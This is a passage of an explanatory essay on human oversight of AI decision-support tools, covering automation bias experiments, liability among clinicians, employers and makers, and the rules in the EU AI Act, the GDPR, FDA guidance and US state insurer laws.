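A doctor who suspects they will be blamed for any mistake may decide differently. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) gives an example. A specialist sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the specialist accepts a false alarm, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If the specialist overrides the alarm, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI is right, the patient suffers from the delay and the specialist may be liable for it.

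Suppose, as an invented example, that missing a cancer harms the patient ten times as much as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then better for the patient, on average, if the chance of cancer is above one in 11, or about 9%. A doctor who also fears a lawsuit might treat a missed cancer as twice as bad, which lowers the threshold to one in 21, or about 5%. If the chance of cancer is 7%, this doctor orders a biopsy that the patient would be better off without. The extra paperwork for an override gives the doctor another reason to order it.

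The AI's alarm is also evidence, so a specialist who orders the biopsy may have sensibly concluded that cancer is more likely than it first seemed. But a hospital that looks only at its records cannot tell whether the specialist ordered the biopsy for that reason or out of fear.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. This approach assumes that doctors who are already short of time can care for their patients and also reliably catch errors made by software they cannot inspect.

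The June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) argues more broadly that this kind of review is often symbolic, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to a cursory approval. It adds that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that constant oversight is unrealistic and may even increase the risk. It also argues that a single reviewer will miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients. The European hiring experiment supports this last point, since the discrimination there was visible only across many decisions.

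"Symbolic" is a fair description of human review when a denial takes 1.2 seconds, but it is too strong for much of the review that researchers have measured. Reviewers in several experiments caught around half of the errors, and a doctor who catches one gives the patient real protection. The viewpoint is more convincing about liability for the errors that reviewers miss. It proposes holding the organisations that design and deploy these tools liable, and giving communities the authority to suspend harmful ones.

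### When the software leaves one option

A platform can also change how responsible its users feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this by having 274 people recruited online oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from the drone. In each, a problem such as bad weather arose, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

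A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would have at least one crash to judge. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

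| | One action available | Two, four or six available |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsible for the crash | Less | More, with no reliable difference among the three groups |
| Accuracy in the first nine rounds | Higher | Lower, with no reliable difference among the three groups |
| Time to decide | Shorter | Longer, with no reliable difference among the three groups |

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing only some options did not detectably improve decisions. The AI made people more accurate only when it left them no choice of action, and then the human added little. People could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not save the drone.

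Some of the difference in felt responsibility may come from memories of earlier crashes, which weakens the experiment's main result. People with several actions available could crash the drone through their own mistakes in the first nine rounds, while those with one action could hardly go wrong until the tenth. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports no change between groups, but its results include a statistically reliable difference between people with one action and people with six.

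Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, yet people who had chosen from several useless actions felt more responsible than people who had only one. A designer could exploit this by adding options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and say they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

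Professionals may react differently from people who are paid to watch a drone for a few minutes. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgical society, reports that surgeons generally accept ultimate responsibility for the patient as "captain of the ship", even when AI is involved. A doctor who feels this responsibility strongly may take the blame for a plan that the platform almost entirely determined.

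### Dividing the liability

Legal liability usually means paying compensation, so courts can divide it among several parties.

| Who pays | Why they might be liable | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Did not take reasonable care in using or checking the AI | Gives the person closest to the case a reason to check | May pay for faults they could not see |
| Employer | Answers for its staff and for its own duty to patients | Controls the workload, the training and the choice of platform | May pass the pressure on to staff |
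| Maker | Designed the software badly or did not warn users | Can correct a fault for every user at once | Patients may struggle to prove the fault |

Courts have decided few cases about AI, so most current guidance is an informed prediction of how they will rule. The most detailed in England is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published in July 2026. It is not binding, but English judges have adopted some of the group's earlier statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. The taskforce concluded that existing law can settle most disputes.

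*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logically defensible. A doctor who does not understand the tool, or does not properly check its output, risks being found negligent. A radiologist could also be negligent for not using an AI system that is very good at finding tumours. The firm advises doctors to record why they agreed with a chatbot's output.

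The employer bears more of the responsibility than a reader might assume from seeing the professional's signature on the record. A hospital trust in England's public health service is liable for its employees' negligence. It also owes patients a duty of care that it cannot hand over to anyone else, so it probably cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI was defective. If the breathless woman's family sued the trust, they would not first have to divide the blame between the doctor and the software. The trust could then try to recover some of the damages from the software's maker.

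The maker's duty depends partly on whether users could have noticed the fault. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) says that the developer of a scan-reading application may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The
 paper compares this to *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held a breast-implant maker liable for not adequately warning surgeons that its implants could rupture. A doctor can protect patients from a product's risks only if the maker has disclosed them. By the same reasoning, the maker of the third clinic's platform should tell doctors which questions the platform leaves out and which diagnoses it hides.

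A company that supplies only the general-purpose AI model underneath such an application is less likely to be liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce does not expect these companies, in most cases, to be liable for harm they could not have foreseen.

Patients harmed by an AI's mistake can still be left without compensation. If the doctor reasonably relied on an AI that was wrong, the doctor was not negligent and the claim against the doctor fails. The patient could instead bring a product liability claim, which does not require proof of negligence, but English product liability law does not clearly cover software that is not part of a physical product. AI built into a scanner might be covered, while a chatbot probably would not be. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, is considering whether to change this. The European Union's new product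 liability rules, which apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, do cover software.

The patient must also prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. For the breathless woman, that means showing that a careful doctor would have found the clot in time. It could be hard to show what the AI would have proposed if the doctor had used it properly, because its output may be impossible to reproduce.

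Some scholars want to divide liability according to what the AI was for. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* describes a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues to hold the developer liable if a clinician used the software properly, but the clinician liable if the software was only assisting. This works for a program that reads an eye scan and gives a result by itself, but works badly for a platform that runs most of the work-up and leaves the final step to a doctor, because the maker can avoid liability by calling the platform "assistive".

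Japan's health ministry stated in 2018 that AI is a tool and that the physician bears final responsibility for the diagnosis. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* questions whether this is still adequate now that AI has more influence on clinical work. It considers a physician who spots an abnormality on a scan, then withdraws the finding because the AI reported nothing. If the physician was right the first time, the AI helped cause the error, but the physician still bears final responsibility under the ministry's rule.

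Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, would look at how much control the physician had in practice. They imagine a clinic that introduces accurate software, reduces its doctors to checking the output and gives each of them more patients because checking is quicker. The doctors end up accepting nearly everything the software produces. If they also carry the liability, they become what earlier writers called a "liability sponge", absorbing blame that belongs partly to the clinic and the manufacturer. Looking at actual control seems the fairest approach, but it would be expensive because a court would need evidence about caseloads, training and what each screen displayed.

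Juries may also be influenced by how a hospital organises the work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain that an AI system had correctly flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, or read it alone first and then again with the AI. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that the jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once.

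The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, but a second reading does show extra care, so the jurors were not irrational. In Everett's trial, however, physicians were not clearly more accurate when they answered before seeing the AI, so a hospital could adopt double reading and protect its radiologists from lawsuits without making patients any safer. In an earlier experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it, so the specialist with the thyroid scan has reason to worry.

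### Why professionals should still answer for their approvals

There is a good case for holding the professional liable anyway. A person who can sign without consequences has less reason to read what they are signing, and experiments on review suggest that people already read too little. Sterz and colleagues note that people who expect to justify their actions may pay closer attention. Liability also gives doctors a reason to refuse an impossible caseload, such as a manager's demand for 300 approvals a day.

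Professionals have long answered for tools they did not build. A doctor does not design the laboratory's blood analyser, and an engineer does not write the software that calculates the load on a bridge, but both are expected to notice an absurd result. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* summarises the taskforce's view that AI raises the same question for a professional as any other tool, which is whether and how to use it. Patients also rely on doctors to answer for their tools, because they chose to trust a doctor and most could not name the company that made the platform.

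Giorgetti and colleagues reply that an X-ray machine records the patient's state and leaves the interpretation to the doctor, while a decision-support platform interprets the information and recommends what to do. This difference is real, but doctors have long relied on other people's interpretations, such as a radiologist's report, and they remain responsible for noticing when a report does not fit the patient.

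The older tradition is also less strict than it sounds. A surgeon is at fault for using a visibly bent needle, but the manufacturer is usually responsible if the flaw is hidden. Under the same rule, professionals using a platform would be liable for errors that a competent person with the same screen, time and training would have caught, and the employer and the platform's maker would be liable for the rest.

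Liability encourages better checking only if reviewers have the time and information to check better. A doctor worried about liability may find the clot if given ten more minutes and the full record, but can do little except agree with the platform if given 96 seconds and a summary, because a bad outcome is easier to defend after an approval than after an override. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may keep quiet even when they think the system is wrong.

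The employer and the maker can also often prevent an error more easily than the professional can. If 10,000 breathless patients a year fill in the questionnaire, the maker can add questions about travel and leg pain once, whereas doctors would have to remember to ask those questions 10,000 times. The maker has less reason to add them if doctors are held responsible for every missed clot.

Holding all three liable therefore makes more sense than choosing one. If the woman's doctor had 15 minutes with her and never asked about her legs, it is fair to hold the doctor partly responsible, even though the questionnaire should have included that question too. If the hospital had the doctor approve her plan remotely, as one of 300 that day, the hospital should bear most of the liability, even if the doctor's name is on the record.

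## What does the law require of the human in the loop?

Liability law determines who pays after an error harms someone. Other laws set rules in advance for how people and software share decisions. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, makes human oversight a condition of selling and using certain systems. Under European data protection law and American medical device law, by contrast, the strictest rules do not apply if a person can properly review the decision.

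### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. In the breathless woman's case, the software company is the provider and the clinic is the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

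| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | The doctor in the third clinic |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Needs to know that the questionnaire leaves out travel |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Might get a training module or a notice on the screen |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Needs to know about any cut-off that hides unlikely diagnoses |
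| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Has a reject button and can add a clot test |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Can abandon the plan and start again by hand |

Clause (a) matters most when the platform has workflow control. Doctors override or stop a system when something looks wrong, but the gap in the questionnaire is not visible on the screen. Telling doctors the platform's overall accuracy would not reveal the gap either. Clause (d) guarantees the power to override but does not limit how many clicks or typed reasons an override may require.

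Article 14 prescribes how people must check a system's output in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their physical features, for example by matching a face in a crowd, the deployer cannot act on a match until two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Article 14 sets no such rule for diagnoses, hiring or benefits.

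The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A regulator could argue that a reviewer with 96 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support". But the Act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

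### Which platforms count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* names several listed uses that involve professionals, including credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and emergency patient triage. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page adds systems that determine whether someone should receive public benefits.

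Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* explains that AI is high-risk under the product route if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the platform in the breathless woman's case would normally be high-risk.

| Platform | High-risk? | Why |
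|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment |
| Scores loan applicants | Yes | Annex III covers credit scoring |
| Advises a caseworker on benefits | Yes | Annex III covers eligibility for public assistance |
| Proposes a diagnosis and tests | Usually | It is a medical device that needs an outside assessment |
| Reviews claims for a private health insurer | Apparently not | Annex III mentions insurance pricing and risk assessment, but not claims |
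| Helps a programmer write code | Usually not | Annex III does not list general programming |
| Selects military targets | No | The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes |

Small differences in what a system does can change whether it is high-risk. In the European Commission's examples, software that judges whether someone is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but software that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. Epic's agent, which finds overdue vaccinations and messages the patient, seems to be the second kind.

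A provider can also exempt a system on the Annex III list by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. No authority reviews this decision before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the exemption because people may rely too heavily on software that only "supports" their decision. The breathless woman's diagnosis also goes wrong during preparation. The exemption does not cover medical devices or systems that profile individuals, which many hiring and credit tools do.

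Before the Act took effect, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk.

### A later start

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

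Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system on the market before the start date is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A company could therefore sell a hiring platform in November 2027, and its customers would not have these oversight duties unless the platform was substantially modified. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

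The amendment also weakened a duty that applies to AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support their staff in learning about it. The change most affects reviewers who use platforms outside the high-risk category, such as private insurers' claims software, because the Act requires little else of their employers.

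### Decisions made "solely" by software

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate the decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention and contest the result. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data.

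Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. On this reading, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve".

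The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

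The judges wanted to close a gap in the customer's protection. The bank could not explain the score, and if only its refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not use Article 22 against SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that a decision can be automated in this sense even if the bank employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet all the AI Act's oversight duties and still make automated decisions under the GDPR.

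The ruling's test is how strongly people rely on the software, not how well they check it. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system might still be found to draw strongly on it. The bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment probably would not be found to do so, although they made poor use of the AI's advice.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions, provided people can learn about a decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest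 it. Tighter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information.

The Act lets ministers define "meaningful" further and otherwise leaves its interpretation to the regulator and the courts. In AI guidance written under the earlier law, the UK's data protection regulator expected reviewers to weigh the recommendation against all the available information, consider other factors and have the authority to reject it. Someone who routinely applies the software's recommendation does not qualify. The Act's mention of profiling could matter in practice because it draws attention to what the software did before the reviewer became involved.

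### How American clinical software avoids device rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress created an exemption in December 2016 for software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency applies the exemption. To qualify, a software function has to meet all four criteria in the statute.

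| Criterion | The third clinic's platform |
|---|---|
| 1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments | Passes, unless it also reads the X-ray or ultrasound |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Passes, because symptoms and ordinary test results count |
| 3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | Probably passes if it only offers options |
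| 4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on them | Doubtful |

On the third criterion, the platform resembles several examples of software that the FDA exempts, including one that analyses symptoms and offers a ranked list of tests to consider. The FDA also exempts standard sets of orders for a professional to choose from. But software fails this criterion if its maker intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgement, and a queue with every test already ticked comes closer to directing the doctor than a list with the boxes left empty.

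**Single recommendations.** In 2022, the FDA read "recommendations" as requiring a list of options, so it treated software that gave one specific answer as a device. Developers complained that sometimes only one option makes sense. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the agency kept its reading of the statute in January 2026 but will not enforce device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance does not define how a developer should judge whether only one option is appropriate.

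One of the FDA's examples is software that shows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the third clinic's platform did not collect information about the flight, it could rate a clot as highly improbable and show only heart failure. The gap in the patient's information would then help justify leaving out the clot. Requiring a list of diagnoses would not necessarily protect patients, though. In Sivaraman's sepsis experiment, physicians shown several options did no better than those shown one.

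**Urgent decisions.** The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to be a device because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. In its examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that gives advice on chronic back pain can also avoid enforcement, but not if the advice is for back pain after an accident.

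This rule is why the FDA issued two versions of the guidance in January. The first, issued on 6 January, moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. The National Law Review noticed that a reference to the limit remained under the third, perhaps by oversight. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January without that reference. Neither change exempted software for urgent decisions from regulation, and the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

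The FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts the clinician. An alarm for a clot in the lung would probably be a device too, whereas a ranked list that never mentions clots might be exempt. A maker could therefore avoid regulation by leaving out the warning the breathless woman most needed. Still, the FDA has good reason to regulate alarms, because the Epic Sepsis Model gave false alerts and missed cases.

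**Independent review.** To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that software list the information it needs, explain in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and flag missing or unexpected patient data. The most relevant information should come first to avoid overloading the professional. One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases and its users have plenty of time, but it is still a device because it does not adequately disclose which information it considers, how varied its training cases were, or what most influenced each recommendation.

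The third clinic's platform could fail for similar reasons. Under the guidance, recommendations should also be based on inputs that do not omit material information, and a recent long flight is material when someone is short of breath. Marking unanswered questions as missing would not help the doctor if the questionnaire had no question about flights.

The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to allow, and does not require doctors to carry out the review. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time". A clinic can give its doctors 96 seconds per patient without changing the software's status. The FDA's rule on time therefore covers medical emergencies but not caseloads.

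### Systems that act

Covington also notes that the January guidance does not explain how newer AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. The agency took up that subject in August 2026 in a discussion paper on generative AI. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper would grade each function by the consequences of a wrong output and by how independently the function acts. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision and acting alone.

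The breathless woman's platform would probably fall under supervised action, because its orders take effect when the doctor approves them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples of how the two scales combine. Without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting a clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade. It also suggests testing whether AI agents stop for a human check before taking an irreversible step.

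The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the general approach of considering both independence and consequences. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper changes no policy, and comments closed only in October.

### When an insurer wants to refuse care

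Some American states regulate the reviewer directly. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers may use AI to help with the review, but the tool may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients.

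Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review a case individually and exercise independent medical judgement before the insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether a nurse or software.

These laws are more specific than the AI Act about what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who signed a batch of medical-necessity denials without opening the files would break both. But neither sets a minimum review time, so a doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds is harder to challenge. Both also let insurers automate approvals, which makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment.

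State laws do not apply to many American patients. Federal law largely overrides them for Medicare Advantage plans, including the ones in the nH Predict lawsuit, and for employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. Medicare's own rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

### The same platform under three regimes

The breathless woman's doctor would have a different legal role in each system.

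| | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | US device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the platform covered? | Yes, as a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Only if the doctor's involvement is not meaningful | Only if the platform fails one of the four criteria |
| From when? | 2 August 2028 | Now | Now |
| Who has the main duty? | Maker and clinic | Clinic | Maker |
| What must the doctor be able to do? | Understand, interpret, override and stop the platform | Change the decision after considering the relevant facts | Review the basis for the recommendations |
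| Does the missing travel question matter? | Yes, if the maker did not explain the gap | Only as evidence that the doctor lacked relevant facts | Yes, it could cost the platform its exemption |

The regimes diverge most when the clinic changes how the doctor works. Suppose the clinic switches the doctor from 15-minute appointments with each patient to remote approval of 300 plans a day. Under the AI Act, the clinic may no longer be giving the doctor the necessary support. Under the GDPR, the plans may become automated decisions, which would trigger the strict conditions for health data. American device law would treat the platform as before, because the maker's intended use has not changed, and malpractice law would have to deal with the clinic.

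### Could a regulator prove automation bias?

Clause (b) of Article 14 names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and nothing in the Act's history explains why lawmakers chose only this one. Article 14 gives the provider the duty to deal with the bias, which they see as a mismatch. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and accountability, which are mostly up to the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers share the duty, because staff can hardly be competent overseers without knowing about the bias, but Article 26 does not mention it.

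Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider therefore has to find out whether its measures work, and that adding a warning to the manual would not satisfy the law. A warning would probably achieve little, since even a 20-hour course did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in Qazi's trial. Breaking the Article 14 rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

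A regulator might want to show that automation bias had occurred before imposing that fine, but a single bad decision is rarely enough evidence. In Cusacovich's experiment, the rate of agreement with a wrong diagnosis was 57% when physicians saw it and 40% when they did not. Taken at face value, these rates imply that about seven in ten of the shared mistakes would have happened even if physicians had not seen the diagnosis. A regulator looking at one such mistake would therefore have to conclude that the software probably didn't cause it.

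Looking at more cases reduces the uncertainty only slowly. That experiment included 98 consultations in which the assistant was wrong, and the difference was still inconclusive. A clinic whose platform is wrong 5% of the time would need nearly 2,000 cases to see as many errors, and it would have no comparison group of doctors who had not seen the suggestions.

For some decisions, nobody can say for certain what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose maker promises that it will select women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may reasonably consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage.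 If people can't agree that the outcome was wrong, they can't show that a reviewer was biased in accepting it.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine what the staff knew about automation bias, how the screen presented the advice, and how long each decision took according to the logs. This seems workable because an expert does not need to know what a doctor was thinking to conclude that 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

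Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the law should require less automation bias instead of mere awareness of it. A strict rule could make people distrust AI too much. A provider worried about fines might fill the screen with warnings, and reviewers might then reject good advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers often did even without such warnings. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, cover every relevant bias, and bind both providers and deployers. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive.

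### Do oversight rules excuse bad systems?

Ben Green raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that most of them depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide. People have trouble judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably solve the problem.

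Green argues that such policies can be worse than useless. The promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise justify. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the seller can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve it.

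EU lawmakers knew about part of this problem. A European Parliament opinion quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in all cases and cited experiments on people trusting AI over their own judgement. The final Act's explanatory text left the warning out. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar complaint from practice, that too many people stop worrying about an AI system once they know a human is checking it.

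Defenders of the rules can answer that the AI Act requires risk management, data quality and accuracy in addition to human oversight, and that Article 14 aims particularly at the risks that remain after those other measures. They can also say it is too strong to claim that reviewers "cannot" provide oversight, since reviewers in several experiments caught around half of the errors. If governments dropped the oversight requirement, many organisations would probably keep the same software and remove the reviewer.

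Another reason for human review does not depend on accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human mistakes so that people keep making the decisions. Someone refused benefits may reasonably want a person to have considered their case, even if the software makes slightly fewer errors. Review serves this purpose only if the reviewer reads the file.

The defence is stronger for the AI Act than for the other two regimes, because the maker's other duties still apply when the reviewer is weak. Under the GDPR, an organisation avoids the stricter rules altogether if it can present its reviewer as meaningful, and under American device law it avoids them if it can present its software as reviewable. Green's worry applies most directly to these two regimes, because there an organisation gains the most from a reviewer who does little actual reviewing.

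His demand for evidence in advance is also compatible with keeping the reviewer. If Laux and Ruschemeier are right about what "effectively" means in Article 14, a provider already needs some proof that people can catch its system's mistakes. Similarly, according to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper suggests testing for automation bias, among other things, before a generative AI device goes on sale.

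## Which designs and working practices improve oversight?

Two recent publications collect most of the options for helping reviewers catch a platform's mistakes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers software, staffing and audits. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Mitchell and colleagues list similar measures for AI agents. They want developers to build software that keeps people thinking, and employers to organise work so that people remain able to think. Both publications draw on earlier research, and neither tests how its measures work together. Experiments support some of the measures, while others are based on common sense and a few notorious failures.

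### Making people stop and think

Software can hold back its proposal until the professional has recorded an opinion. Mitchell and colleagues add that this leaves a record to audit later. The trials comparing whether the professional or the AI goes first gave this approach mixed support, but a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 is more favourable. In that study, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

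Deferring to an AI that is usually right can still raise average accuracy, so answering first is most useful when the AI's mistakes are serious or nobody knows how often it makes them. Answering first takes the professional a few minutes per case. In the third clinic, the doctor would also have to answer before reading the platform's summary, because the summary leaves out the flight.

Designs that interrupt people in this way are called cognitive forcing functions. They began as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested them on AI advice in 2021. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that withholding information or making people commit to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. Later results were less consistent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people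 judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested newer kinds of pause on AI-written plans, which are closer to what a platform with workflow control produces. They gave 214 people recruited online five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

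After a first look at the plan, one group had to identify the assumptions behind it. A second group answered "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions was the most effective at stopping people from accepting flawed plans, and it did not increase mental effort. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although they were less effective. Combining the two exercises brought no further benefit and may have done harm.

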